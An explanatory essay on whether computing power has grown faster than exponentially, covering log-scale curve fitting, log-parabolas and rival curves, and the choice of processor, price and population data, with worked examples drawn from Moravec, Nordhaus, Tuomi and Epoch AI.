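# Is Computing Growing Faster than Exponentially? Fitting Curves to Processor Counts and Power, and Comparing Them with Human Population

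## What "faster than exponential" means, and what is being counted

A processor is the part of a computer that carries out instructions. In the 1940s the world had a handful of electronic computers. It now has billions of processors, in phones, cars and data centres, each far more powerful than those early machines. Most writers call this growth exponential, which means growth by a constant percentage a year. Some make the stronger claim that the yearly percentage has itself risen, which would make the growth faster than exponential, or superexponential.

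Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the claim its best-known form. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, charted how much computing $1,000 bought from 1900 onwards and took the upward curve of the points as a sign of "an accelerating rate of innovation". Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, drew a similar chart from 49 machines and used it to forecast when $1,000 of computing would match a human brain. Both charts assume that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive, as Moravec (1998) states outright in *Power and Presence*. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, judged the personal computers of 1999 a millionfold too weak to do the work of a brain, a gap of about twenty doublings. By Moravec's own figures, computer power at a given price doubled every two years before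 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. At those rates the gap would take 40, 30 or 20 years to close, and less than 20 if the doublings keep coming faster. An early objection to the chart came from Hal (1999), in the mailing-list post *Re: REVIEW: Kurzweil talk*, who argued that it lacked the weaker machines of the 1990s because competition had driven them off the market, and that their absence alone could make the curve turn upward.

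### Exponential growth on a logarithmic scale

Exponential growth need not be fast. Savings at 2 percent interest grow exponentially. What marks the pattern is a constant doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. If r is the growth rate, in the sense of the yearly rise in the natural logarithm of the quantity, then

doubling time = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.69 / r.

A rate of 0.35 gives a doubling time of two years and compounds to an increase of about 41 percent a year. With steady doubling, each doubling adds as much as everything that came before it. Gray (1999) writes in *What Next?* that if processing doubles every 18 months, the industry builds as much of it in the next 18 months as in all of history up to now.

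On an ordinary graph, every exponential curve looks nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply, so an upward bend there is not evidence of faster-than-exponential growth. A logarithmic scale avoids this problem by giving equal distances to equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Here are two invented quantities that both start at 1, with their base-10 logarithms, which are their heights on such a scale.

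| Year | Doubles every 2 years | Height on log scale | Doubling time shrinks | Height on log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 32 | 1.5 | 32 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 3.0 | 2,048 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 4.5 | 262,144 | 5.4 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 6.0 | 67,108,864 | 7.8 |

The steadily doubling quantity climbs 1.5 units every decade, so its line is straight. The quantity with the shrinking doubling time climbs 1.5 units in the first decade, then 1.8, 2.1 and 2.4, because each decade contains one more doubling than the one before. Its line bends upward, which is what "faster than exponential" means. A line that rises but bends downward shows growth slower than exponential.

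Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, drew his 1965 graph of components per chip on a logarithmic scale, with only a handful of points. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) extends the plot past 2020 and finds that transistor counts still follow nearly a straight line, doubling about every two years. Moore's law in its original form is therefore a claim of plain exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. It does not cover speed, price or the number of chips in the world.

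### Two curves called a parabola

People who suspect an upward bend often try to describe it with a parabola. The word can mean two very different things here.

A parabola in the raw numbers has the form y = a + bt + ct², where t is time. For example, y = 1 + t + t², with t in years, reaches 111 after ten years, when the steady doubling in the table has reached 32. After twenty years the parabola is at 421 and steady doubling is at 1,024, and after forty the parabola is at 1,641 and steady doubling is above a million. The parabola's growth rate is (1 + 2t) / (1 + t + t²), which is close to 2/t for large t and so falls towards zero. Its doubling time therefore lengthens, from under 4 years at year 10 to 14 years at year 40. Every growing exponential eventually overtakes such a curve, and even one that starts at 1 and grows by 1 percent a year overtakes this one in a little under 1,500 years.

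A parabola on the logarithmic scale, or log-parabola, has the form

ln y = a + bt + ct².

Here the growth rate is b + 2ct, so it changes by the same amount every year, and the doubling time is ln 2 / (b + 2ct). The coefficient c is the curvature. If c is zero, the curve is an exponential; if c is positive, it eventually outgrows every exponential; and if c is negative, it slows, peaks and falls. The quantity with the shrinking doubling time in the table is a log-parabola with a = 0, b = 0.312 and c = 0.0035. Its growth rate rises by about 0.007 a year, which cuts the doubling time from 2.2 years at the start to 1.2 years at year 40. By then the quantity is 64 times as large as the one that doubled steadily. A log-parabola stays finite at every date, whereas hyperbolic growth would reach infinity at a particular moment. From here on, "parabola" means the log-parabola.

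Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, fitted the same curve, which they call the "quadratic exponential", and three other faster-than-exponential curves to 800 years of small arms, from longbows to assault rifles. They reason that if the yearly percentage growth is rising, the simplest assumption is that it rises in a straight line. They write the curve as exp[θ₂(t − θ₁)²], which has two constants where the log-parabola has three. Without the third constant, their curve must have a minimum of exactly 1 when θ₂ is positive, whatever unit the data use, whereas in the log-parabola a change of units only shifts a and leaves the curvature unchanged.

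Doubling times shrink only when the relative growth rate, the yearly increase divided by the current size, is rising. Acceleration alone does not guarantee this. The raw parabola always accelerates, in the sense that each year adds more than the last, yet its doubling time lengthens. *Jolting Technologies* (2025), which deals with the capabilities of AI systems, notes that even a positive "jolt" (the third derivative, or the rate at which acceleration increases) does not guarantee shorter doubling times. An ordinary exponential has a positive jolt, but its doubling time never changes.

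### Four quantities and how they combine

"The growth of computing" can refer to at least four things: the number of processors, the computing power of one processor, the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys (price-performance), and the total computing power of all machines in use at one time (installed capacity). A bend in the curve for one need not appear in the curves for the others.

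Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the computers available to robotics researchers stayed at about one MIPS, a million instructions per second, for decades while the price of that power fell. Such a machine cost about a million dollars in the 1970s, but by the mid-1980s a workstation of equal power cost tens of thousands. On a logarithmic scale, power per machine was flat over those years while power per dollar climbed steadily. Power per machine began to rise only around 1990.

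Counting processors can be just as misleading, because chips differ in computing power. The research institute Epoch AI tracks sales of AI chips and converts them to H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. For the third quarter of 2023, Epoch AI estimates similar numbers of Google's TPU v5e chips (about 249,000) and Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips (about 260,000). But the Google chips had a combined computing power of about 49,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of the Nvidia total.

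Installed capacity is the number of processors multiplied by their average power. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, because ln(number × power) = ln(number) + ln(power). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides figures to illustrate this from the leading AI supercomputers of 2019 to 2025. The yearly factors below come from that paper, except for power per dollar, which is 2.5 divided by 1.9.

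| Quantity | Yearly factor | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per machine | 1.6 | 0.47 | 18 months |
| Power per chip | 1.6 | 0.47 | 18 months |
| Power of the whole machine | 2.5 | 0.92 | 9 months |
| Hardware cost of the machine | 1.9 | 0.64 | 13 months |
| Power per dollar | 1.3 | 0.27 | 30 months |

The growth rates for the number of chips and the power per chip add up to the rate for the whole machine, apart from rounding. Percentages can't be added this way, because 60 percent and 60 percent compound to 156 percent. The rate for power per dollar is the rate for power minus the rate for cost. The same set of machines therefore yields doubling times from nine months to two and a half years, and comparing a price-performance figure from one decade with a total-power figure from another can make growth appear to speed up when it did not.

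The balance between more chips and better chips shifts over time. Hilbert (2014) calculated in *How Much of the Global Information and Communication Explosion Is Driven by More...* that better technology contributed two to six times as much as additional devices to the growth of information technology from 1986 to 2007. In the leading AI supercomputers, more chips and better chips have recently contributed about equally. The number of chips mattered more in one recent quarter of shipments by Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second and that the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled, which implies a gain of about 21 percent in power per chip.

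When quantities are multiplied, their curvatures add, just as their growth rates do. The product of two exponentials is another exponential, so a bend in the product has to come from a bend in at least one of the factors. But any worldwide total is a sum over many kinds of machine, and a sum of exponentials can bend even when none of its parts do. Suppose one kind starts with 1,000 units of capacity and doubles every four years, while another starts with 1 unit and doubles every year. Their total grows about 7-fold in the first decade and about 160-fold in the second, because the faster-growing kind comes to make up most of it. On a logarithmic scale, the total bends upward during the changeover and then settles into a new straight line. Installed capacity can therefore bend upward even if no single technology's growth rate has increased.

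Installed capacity also differs from the power shipped in one year, and the two grow at the same rate only under steady exponential growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and that newly installed power was 2.7 times that of 2024. If the stock at the end of 2024 is set to 1, it was 3 a year later, so 2025 added 2 and 2024 added 2/2.7, or 0.74. Ignoring retired chips, the stock was therefore 0.26 at the end of 2023 and grew almost fourfold in 2024. The fourfold figure is sensitive to rounding. It is more certain that growth slowed in 2025, even though the stock tripled, because the stock's growth slows whenever additions grow by a smaller factor than the stock.

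### Two meanings of "relative to population"

Comparing processors with people is also ambiguous. The plainer meaning is the number of processors per person over time, and any of the other quantities can replace the processor count. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports AI capacity of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, or about one for every 550 people in a population of about 8.2 billion. The growth rate of processors per person is the growth rate of processors minus that of population, so if processors grow at a rate of 0.20 and population at 0.02, processors per person grow at 0.18. Human population has grown so much more slowly than computing that dividing by it changes little.

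The other meaning compares the number of processors with population instead of time. Each year is a point on a graph with population on the horizontal axis and the number of processors on the vertical axis, both logarithmic. If both quantities grow exponentially, the points fall on a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the two growth rates. In this example the slope is 0.20/0.02 = 10, so a 1 percent increase in population goes with about 10 percent more processors. Devendra Sahal applied the same algebra to the cost of manufactured goods in 1979. According to Scientific American, Sahal pointed out that Moore's law, which relates cost to time, and Wright's law, which relates cost to the quantity produced, are equivalent when production grows exponentially.

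The equivalence fails once population stops growing at a constant rate, and world population growth has slowed since the 1960s. If population growth in the example falls from 0.02 to 0.01 while processor growth stays at 0.20, growth in processors per person rises only from 0.18 to 0.19, a bend that would be hard to see. On the plot against population, however, the slope doubles from 10 to 20, and the line turns sharply upward solely because population growth slowed.

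## Choosing the data: processor counts, computing power and price

Fitting a curve to the growth of computing first requires deciding what to count, in which unit, at what price and date, and which machines to include. Some of these decisions only move the curve up or down, others change its slope, and a few can add or remove a bend.

### What counts as one processor

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 32 general-purpose processors and 256 chips that could only work on chess positions. It counts as 1, 32 or 288 processors, depending on whether we count whole computers, general-purpose processors or all the chips. Its computing power also depends on the task. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one. Moravec (1998) multiplied these figures in *When will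 computer hardware match the human brain?* and rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS for chess. He rated it at about 1,000 MIPS for any other work.

A large number of processors can also deliver little computing power. Moravec gives an example in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, in the exchange that opens with Hanson (1998). In 1992 he tried to run a robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine CM-2, which had 4,096 tiny processors linked in a grid. The processors exchanged data so slowly that the program never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the 20 MIPS of the Sparc-2 workstation on his desk.

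A count of the world's processors depends heavily on microcontrollers, the small, cheap chips in devices such as washing machines and car locks. The largest published count comes from Arm, a British company whose processor designs other firms build into their own chips. Arm reports that more than 375 billion chips based on its designs have shipped so far. That figure doesn't separate chips in sensors from those in phones and servers, and it excludes all processors of other designs, including Intel's.

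Arm's totals are also too coarse for curve fitting, because they can't show a gradual change in the growth rate. Quartr's *Arm (ARM) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2025) gives more than 325 billion chips for the fiscal quarter that ended in June 2025, and Arm has since published "over 350 billion" and then the current figure. If Arm updates the number only every 25 billion chips, as these values suggest, the first total could be as high as 350 billion and the last as high as 400 billion. Growth between them would then be anywhere from 7 to 23 percent.

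A running total also includes chips that people threw away years ago. If shipments have grown at a steady rate g and each chip works for L years, the share of all chips ever shipped that is still in use is

1 − e^(−gL).

If g is 0.10 and chips have a working life of five years, 39 percent of them would still be in use, or about 150 billion of Arm's 375 billion. With a working life of ten years, it would be 63 percent, or about 240 billion. As long as the working life stays the same, the stock in use grows at the same rate as the running total, so choosing the stock or the total affects only the level of the curve. If chips start to last longer, the stock in use grows faster for a while, and its curve bends upward even if shipments keep growing at the same rate.

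Leaving out AI chips would barely change a count of chips, but it could remove a large part of the total computing power. At the start of 2026, AI chips had a combined power of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Even if that took 40 million chips, they would amount to only about one for every 9,000 chips in Arm's total.

A core is a unit that can run a program independently, and one chip can hold many. Arm reports shipments of more than a billion cores in its Neoverse line for data centres, but at 100 cores a chip, a billion cores would be only 10 million chips. Arm also sees demand shifting to data-centre chips with more cores, so the number of cores grows faster than the number of chips. If the number of these chips grew at a rate of 0.10 a year and the number of cores per chip doubled every five years, a rate of 0.14, the number of cores would grow at 0.24. It would double in about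 three years, while the number of chips would take seven. Processors for personal computers had a single core until the middle of the 2000s, so a count of cores matches the count of chips until then and grows faster afterwards. This looks like a bend in the curve even if chip production kept growing at the same rate.

Integration, by contrast, lowers the count. Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that personal computers of the 1980s often had one processor for whole numbers and a separate one for floating-point numbers, which have a movable decimal point. Later chips did both jobs, so the count per computer fell as computers improved. To measure how the world's computing has grown, it is safest to count the chips in use by class and measure their power separately, because a count doesn't reflect the quality of the chips.

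### Units of computing power

MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, was the usual unit of computing power until the 1990s. An instruction is one basic step, such as adding two numbers, but some instructions do more than others. Tuomi notes that a million instructions a second represents very different amounts of computing depending on whether each instruction handles one bit or a thousand. Clock speed, the number of ticks a processor makes each second, is an even worse measure. Intel's 8088, the processor in the first IBM personal computers, needed about 12 ticks for an average instruction. By 2002 processors could complete three or more instructions per tick, so at the same clock speed they completed at least 36 times as many instructions as the 8088.

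Scientific and AI computing measure speed in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. The speed depends on precision, the number of bits used to represent each number. Physics simulations usually need 64 bits, while AI systems can use 16 or 8. Peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves. A chart that used 64-bit speeds for old machines and 8-bit speeds for new ones would therefore show an eightfold increase, or three doublings, from the change in precision alone. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* avoids this error by basing its H100-equivalents on peak 8-bit speed throughout, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. The peak speed on a specification sheet still differs from what a chip achieves in practice.

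Measured growth also depends on software. The Wikipedia article *Millions of instructions per second* gives results on the Whetstone test, a standard program for timing arithmetic. In 1982 an 8088 with a separate arithmetic chip scored 0.01 with a compiler for the BASIC language (a compiler translates a program into the processor's own instructions). A 2007 Intel Core 2 Duo, using one of its two cores, scored 59 with a BASIC compiler and 2,403 with a modern C compiler. Using the Core 2 Duo's BASIC score, the gain is 5,900-fold in 25 years, a doubling time of 24 months. Using its C score, the gain on the same hardware is 240,000-fold, a doubling time of 17 months. Someone who cares about what a buyer could get done might prefer the second figure, since better compilers are a real gain, but it measures compilers as well as chips.

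No single test covers both an adding machine from 1900 and a chip from 2026, so a long series has to join several tests end to end. The column headings in McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003* run from the time a machine took to do one addition, through thousands of operations per second and LINPACK (a test that solves systems of equations), to four generations of tests from the industry body SPEC. According to Tuomi, test makers deliberately made new versions incompatible with old ones, and SPEC revised its 1989 suite in 1992 partly because computer manufacturers had learned to write compilers that did well on the test programs. To link two tests, whoever builds the series needs machines measured on both, and has to assume that the ratio between their two scores is the same for other machines.

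In the 1998 exchange, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg argued that MIPS depends heavily on the test and the processor's design, and that comparisons between very different machines may mean little. Moravec replied that the chart counted one point on SPEC's 1992 test as 1 MIPS and one point on the 1995 test as 40, and that the various tests usually agreed to within a factor of two.

An error of a factor of two matters little over a century, where it is one doubling among forty or more, but it matters a great deal over a few years. At a doubling time of 18 months, Moravec's figure for the 1980s, computing power would have doubled 4.7 times from 1990 to 1997. If a faulty conversion made the 1997 machines look twice as fast as they were, the count would be 5.7 doublings and the doubling time would appear to be 15 months, which would account for half of the fall from 18 months to 12 that Moravec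 reported. Only an error of a factor of five would account for all of it, and that is more than Moravec's margin allows. Conversion errors within that margin could exaggerate the late bend, but could not alone have produced all of it.

The figures at the other end of the chart are less certain. Herman Hollerith's tabulator, built to count the United States census, processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours during a government test in 1889, or about one card every two seconds. *The Progress of Computing*, an earlier working paper by the economist William Nordhaus, notes that the machine could not subtract, multiply or divide. Its rating in instructions per second depends on how many instructions a modern computer would need to handle one card. With one instruction per card, the rating is 0.5 instructions per second, and with a hundred it is 50. The higher rating leaves less growth for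 the early decades, so the whole curve bends upward more strongly. No conversion factor accounts for the many other jobs a modern chip can do.

A conversion error that affects every machine equally acts like a change of units, so it does not alter the shape of the curve. AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset*, a spreadsheet version of the numbers in Nordhaus's working paper, includes a warning that these numbers appear to differ from other sources by orders of magnitude. If the discrepancy is constant over time, the data can still show whether growth accelerated, but not when computers reach a given power. If it changes over time, the data cannot reliably show either.

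### Prices and dates

Dividing power by price requires a second set of choices, about how to measure price. According to figures Tuomi cites, the median price of a desktop computer in the United States roughly doubled between 1976 and 1990, then fell back close to its 1978 level by 1999. The machines of 1999 were far better, and economists have two main ways of allowing for that. A matched-model index follows the price of an unchanged model from year to year. A hedonic index uses statistics to estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or speed, and from that calculates the price of a fixed bundle of features. The matched-model method misses any gain that arrives with a new model, so it tends to show slower progress. In one study of computer processors from 1972 to 1984 that Tuomi reports, prices fell by 19.2 percent a year on the hedonic method, halving every 3.3 years, and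 by 8.5 percent a year on the matched-model method, halving every 7.8 years.

Whether the fall in computer prices appears to accelerate can depend on the method used to estimate it. Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated that quality-adjusted prices of desktop computers fell by 18 percent a year from 1976 to 1989, by 34 percent from 1989 to 1994 and by 41 percent from 1994 to 1999. The halving time shrinks from 42 months to 20 and then to 16, much the same speed-up as in Moravec's chart. But the economist Ariel Pakes, after comparing several methods, estimated that personal computer prices fell by about 17 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, a halving time of 45 months. That is close to Berndt's rate for 1976 to 1989, so comparing those two estimates shows no acceleration.

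Tuomi used studies of this kind to dispute the popular claim that the price of computing halves every 18 months. Most estimates available around 1990 showed prices falling by 20 to 30 percent a year, which Tuomi converts into halving times of 45 and 32 months. But those are the doubling times for growth of 20 and 30 percent. A price that falls by 20 percent a year halves in 37 months, and one that falls by 30 percent halves in 23. Tuomi's objection still holds, since halving in 18 months requires a fall of 37 percent a year, but the gap is smaller than Tuomi calculated.

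Each machine also needs a date, and there are several to choose from. Memory chips that held 16 kilobits went on sale in 1976, but their sales peaked years later, and Tuomi suggests dating them to 1983 if the aim is to place each chip at its cheapest. Intel announced its Itanium processor in 1994 and delivered it in 2001. Tuomi remarks that it's easy to draw a straight line on a logarithmic chart if one may move the points sideways. Moving them can also produce a curve. If power doubles every 18 months, a machine dated three years too early appears to have four times the trend value. Someone who dated old machines by their sales and the newest by their announcements, perhaps because sales figures did not exist yet, would find an upturn at the end of the series.

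### Which machines get into the series

Moravec's chart rests on about 150 machines, and students in a computer architecture class at New York University supplied the data for 1987 to 1994. Moravec published the numbers along with the chart. Sandberg tried to fit a hyperbolic curve to them and reported that the data seemed to be "just superexponential". By Moravec's account, calculation became a thousand times faster from 1900 to 1940, and the amount of computing at a given cost grew a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, which means average doubling times of four years and two years. Much of the bend in the curve therefore comes at the change from mechanical calculators to electronic computers.

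Kurzweil's chart does not provide independent support, because the references for a later version of it, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, include both Moravec's machine data and his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The other references are mostly timelines, computer histories, online museums and magazines such as *BYTE* and *PC Magazine*. Historians tend to write about outstanding machines, and magazines tend to review the newest ones, so neither gives a fair sample of what people were using.

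In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus measured the performance of machines over about a century and a half, rather than counting their components. He found that performance has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since the days of hand calculation, depending on the standard. The upper figure is 45 times the lower one, but both imply similar average growth rates. Over a hundred years, the lower figure means 41 doublings, or one every 2.5 years, and the upper figure means 46, or one every 2.2 years. Growth was uneven, with a major break in the trend around the Second World War.

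The best-known selection problem is in the 1990s part of Moravec's chart. In earlier decades the points form a broad band, because at any time some machines gave much better value than others. In the 1990s they cluster near its upper edge. Moravec attributes this to competition in his caption, while Hal suspected that the upturn came from machines missing from the chart.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that the machines on sale at any time differ by up to a factor of 100 in power per dollar, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that the whole range doubles every 18 months. From 1990 to 1997 it rises by 4.7 doublings. If the lower half of the range disappears during those years, the average of the remaining machines rises by a further quarter of the range's width, a factor of about 3, or 1.7 doublings. The average therefore gains 6.3 doublings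 in seven years and appears to double every 13 months. This is most of the way from 18 months to 12, although the best machines still double every 18 months.

The gain was real, since buyers in 1997 got better value, partly because poor-value machines were no longer sold. But such a gain can happen only once. When the band has become narrow, the average can rise only as fast as the upper edge, so extending the 12-month doubling time into the future would give too high a forecast. Hal suggested that if the missing machines were included, the data would fit slow growth up to 1940, fast growth from 1940 to 1960 and a slightly slower, constant rate after that. This remains a conjecture because no company built those machines, but it is a reason to fit the upper edge separately.

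Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee kept only machines that set a record, and Béla Nagy and colleagues later used their data to test formally for the bend. Weak machines can disappear from the data without affecting a series of records, but the series does depend on how many machines the compilers knew about. The best of a hundred machines will usually beat the best of five, even when both groups come from the same range of performance. If the compilers knew of few machines from 1920 and many from 1990, their later records lie closer to the true maximum for their time, which makes growth look somewhat faster than it was. Records also describe what was possible, which may be far from what most people had.

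Including every processor model, rather than one per generation, can make growth appear to slow. Intel's usual chart of transistor counts, with one chip per generation, starts at 2,250 in 1971 and reaches 42 million in 2000, a doubling time of about 24 months. Tuomi plotted all of Intel's processors up to the Pentium III and Celeron, including cheap and low-power versions. The counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 appeared and every 54 months in the first Pentium families. Counts then rose quickly again when Intel moved memory onto the processor, which took the Celeron from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within a few months of 1998.

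Tuomi went too far in concluding that no well-defined criterion or data could support the claim that computing power had grown exponentially. Irregular steps around a trend do not refute it, and even if the choice of unit shifts the total by a factor of 45, a gain of more than a trillionfold remains. Tuomi's evidence is much stronger against claims about the exact doubling time, and strongest against claims that the doubling time has changed, because a change in the growth rate is a small effect that most of the choices described so far can produce.

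None of these series measures how much computing power the world had. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated this for 1986 to 2007 as the installed capacity of the world's machines. Their total avoids the need to pick representative models, since cheap and expensive machines count in proportion to their numbers. But the series has only four values, and a log-parabola has three constants, which leaves just one degree of freedom for checking whether the curve fits.

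*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes Epoch AI's series on AI chips, which starts in 2022 and combines earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press coverage to estimate how many chips of each model each designer sold. Most of its 90 percent ranges extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon. Where a source gives only a yearly or half-yearly figure, Epoch AI spreads it evenly over the quarters, which hides any growth within the period and can create a sudden jump at its end. The series counts chips when they are delivered, so it includes some that aren't running yet, and it doesn't subtract retired ones.

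The series covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. If the last three made up a fifth of all sales in 2024 and had a similar share before, adding them would raise recorded sales by a quarter that year and the growth rate by 0.22, purely through better coverage. Epoch AI replies that the stock has grown so fast that the last two years of sales make up a large majority of it. This is a good answer for the current total, but it is less reassuring on whether growth sped up between 2022 and 2024. Following Nvidia alone, or starting in 2024, is better for that question.

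| Series | Quantity | Period | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | MIPS per $1,000 | 1900–1997 | Few weak machines in the 1990s |
| McCallum | Speed and price of processors | 1944–2003 | Many conversions between tests |
| Nordhaus | Performance and cost of computing | About 150 years | Result varies 45-fold with the standard |
| Koh and Magee | Record-holding machines | About a century | Says little about typical machines |
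| Hilbert and López | World installed capacity | 1986–2007 | Only four values |
| Arm | Chips shipped, running total | Up to 2026 | Coarse rounding; includes discarded chips |
| Epoch AI | AI chips sold and their power | Since 2022 | Designers enter in different years |

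## Fitting a parabola and its rivals

Anyone with a spreadsheet can fit a log-parabola to data for a series of machines in a few minutes, but interpreting the result takes more care because several other curves usually fit the same data about as well and give very different forecasts.

### The procedure

The first step is to take the logarithm of each machine's computing power, or of its power per dollar. In a fit to the raw numbers, the newest machines alone would determine the curve. By Moravec's figures, computing per dollar grew more than ten-trillionfold from 1900 to 1997, and a 10 percent error in the figure for a 1997 machine is over ten times the whole figure for a 1990 machine. With logarithms, a 10 percent error counts the same in every year.

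The next step is to measure time from the middle of the data, so that s = year − middle year. This doesn't change the shape of the fitted curve, but it makes the constants much easier to handle. Between 1900 and 2000, the calendar year has a correlation of 0.99998 with its own square, so bt and ct² become huge terms that nearly cancel. In the example below, rounding c from 0.0009375 to 0.0009 changes the value for 2026 by 154 powers of ten with calendar years, but only by a factor of 1.9 with years counted from 1940. Statisticians call the correlation between the year and its square structural multicollinearity, and courses such as Penn State's *Multicollinearity & Other Regression Pitfalls* teach centring as a way to reduce it. Centring also makes b the growth rate at the midpoint of the data.

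The fit itself uses least squares. It chooses a, b and c to make the sum of the squared misses as small as possible:

Σ (ln yᵢ − a − bsᵢ − csᵢ²)².

Although a parabola bends, each of its constants only multiplies a known number, so their best values are the one exact solution of three linear equations. Most of the rival curves need a search that starts from a guess. *Fitting Nature's Basic Functions I. Polynomials and Linear Least Squares* (Rust, 2001) explains the assumptions under which least squares gives the best linear unbiased estimate. Computing data violate one of these assumptions, which is that the errors are independent. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) reports that machines close together in time tend to fall on the same side of the trend, so ordinary least squares makes the result look more certain than it is.

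The final step is to calculate the growth rate, b + 2cs, and the doubling time, ln 2 / (b + 2cs). Both are most reliable in the middle of the data, although people usually want the rate at the latest date. If the machines are spread evenly across the period and their errors are independent, the growth rate is four times as uncertain at either end as at the midpoint, because an error in c has its greatest effect at the ends.

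### A worked example

Moravec summarised the early part of his chart as a gain of roughly a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and roughly a millionfold from 1940 to 1980. The thousandfold figure is for machines relative to manual calculation, but this example treats both as gains in the same quantity. If the level in 1900 is 1, the base-10 logarithms for 1900, 1940 and 1980 are 0, 3 and 9.

With s counted from 1940, the middle point gives a = 3. The two outer points differ by 9 over 80 years, so b = 9/80 = 0.1125. Their sum is 9, which must equal 2a + 2 × 40² × c, so c = 3/3,200 = 0.0009375. The curve is

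log₁₀ y = 3 + 0.1125s + 0.0009375s².

With t counted from 1900, the same curve is log₁₀ y = 0.0375t + 0.0009375t². Its slope is in powers of ten per year, so the doubling time is 0.301 divided by the slope. That gives 8.0 years in 1900, 2.7 in 1940, 1.6 in 1980 and 1.1 in 2026.

The parabola passes exactly through all three points, but this is no evidence for it, because a curve with three adjustable constants can be fitted to nearly any three points. The double exponential log₁₀ y = 3(2^(t/40) − 1) passes through them too. For 2026 the parabola gives log₁₀ y = 19.6 and the double exponential gives 23.6, a ten-thousandfold difference in computing power. A hyperbola, log₁₀ y = −14.36 log₁₀(1 − t/104.7), also matches the points and reaches infinity in 2004.

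The table shows the base-10 logarithms that each curve gives for later years. The piecewise exponential changes its growth rate in 1940, and the straight line is the least-squares fit.

| Curve fitted to 1900, 1940 and 1980 | 1990 | 1997 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential) | 9.6 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Piecewise exponential | 10.5 | 11.6 | 15.9 |
| Parabola | 11.0 | 12.5 | 19.6 |
| Double exponential | 11.3 | 13.1 | 23.6 |
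| Hyperbola | 12.2 | 16.3 | infinite since 2004 |
| Moravec's own doubling times | 11.0 | 13.1 | – |

Only the straight line misses the original points. It is ten times too high in 1940 and about three times too low in 1900 and 1980. It still accounts for 96 percent of the variation in the logarithms, even though the growth rate doubled in 1940. Any steadily climbing line fits well by this measure when a series rises this much, so a high percentage does not show that growth was exponential.

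The bottom row extends the series from 1980 using Moravec's doubling times of 18 months in the 1980s and a year in the 1990s. The parabola is right for 1990 but too low by a factor of 4.5 for 1997, while the double exponential is too high by a factor of 1.8 for 1990 and right for 1997. This particular hyperbola is more than a thousand times too high for 1997, which is strong evidence against it, but these points don't show which of the other two curves is better. In the caption to his chart, Moravec suggests that competition was probably squeezing weak machines out of the market faster in the 1990s. If so, the 1997 figure may overstate the trend. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, that effect was a factor of about 3, enough to account for most of the parabola's shortfall.

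With five points, least squares has real work to do. Counting s from 1960, the best parabola is

log₁₀ y = 5.56 + 0.157s + 0.00108s².

It is within a factor of two of every point, about the accuracy Moravec claimed for his unit conversions, and it accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation. But its value for 2026 is 20.6, ten times the forecast from three points.

Small errors in the data grow just as quickly. If the gain from 1940 to 1980 was two millionfold instead of a millionfold, the three-point parabola gives a value ten times higher for 2026. The figures in Moravec's summary are far too rounded to rule out a twofold error.

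### The parabola's oddities

Every log-parabola that bends upward has a lowest point, at t = −b/(2c). In the three-point example, this is 1880. Before then, the curve shows computing power falling each year, and it gives 1820 the same value as 1940. The double exponential instead keeps falling as we go back in time, levelling off at a thousandth of its 1900 value.

The dip is harmless if it lies well before the data, but it can also fall inside them. Nordhaus estimated in *The Progress of Computing* that computing improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War and by an average of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001. A parabola through the levels these figures imply for 1840, 1940 and 2001 falls about 200-fold by 1885 so that it can climb steeply enough afterwards. Its doubling time in 2001 is 14 months, compared with 19 months for growth of 55 percent a year. A parabola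 fitted across a sudden break therefore exaggerates how fast computing is growing at the end. NIST's *Is there a simple model?*, a page from an engineering statistics handbook, warns that polynomials are likely to miss sharp changes because they assume a smooth curve.

Extended into the future, the parabola has the mildest steady acceleration of the curves compared here, because its growth rate rises by the same amount each year. In the three-point example, its doubling time would fall to one month in about the year 3800, compared with around 2145 for the double exponential. Unlike the hyperbola, the parabola never reaches infinity, so there is no date at which it must fail.

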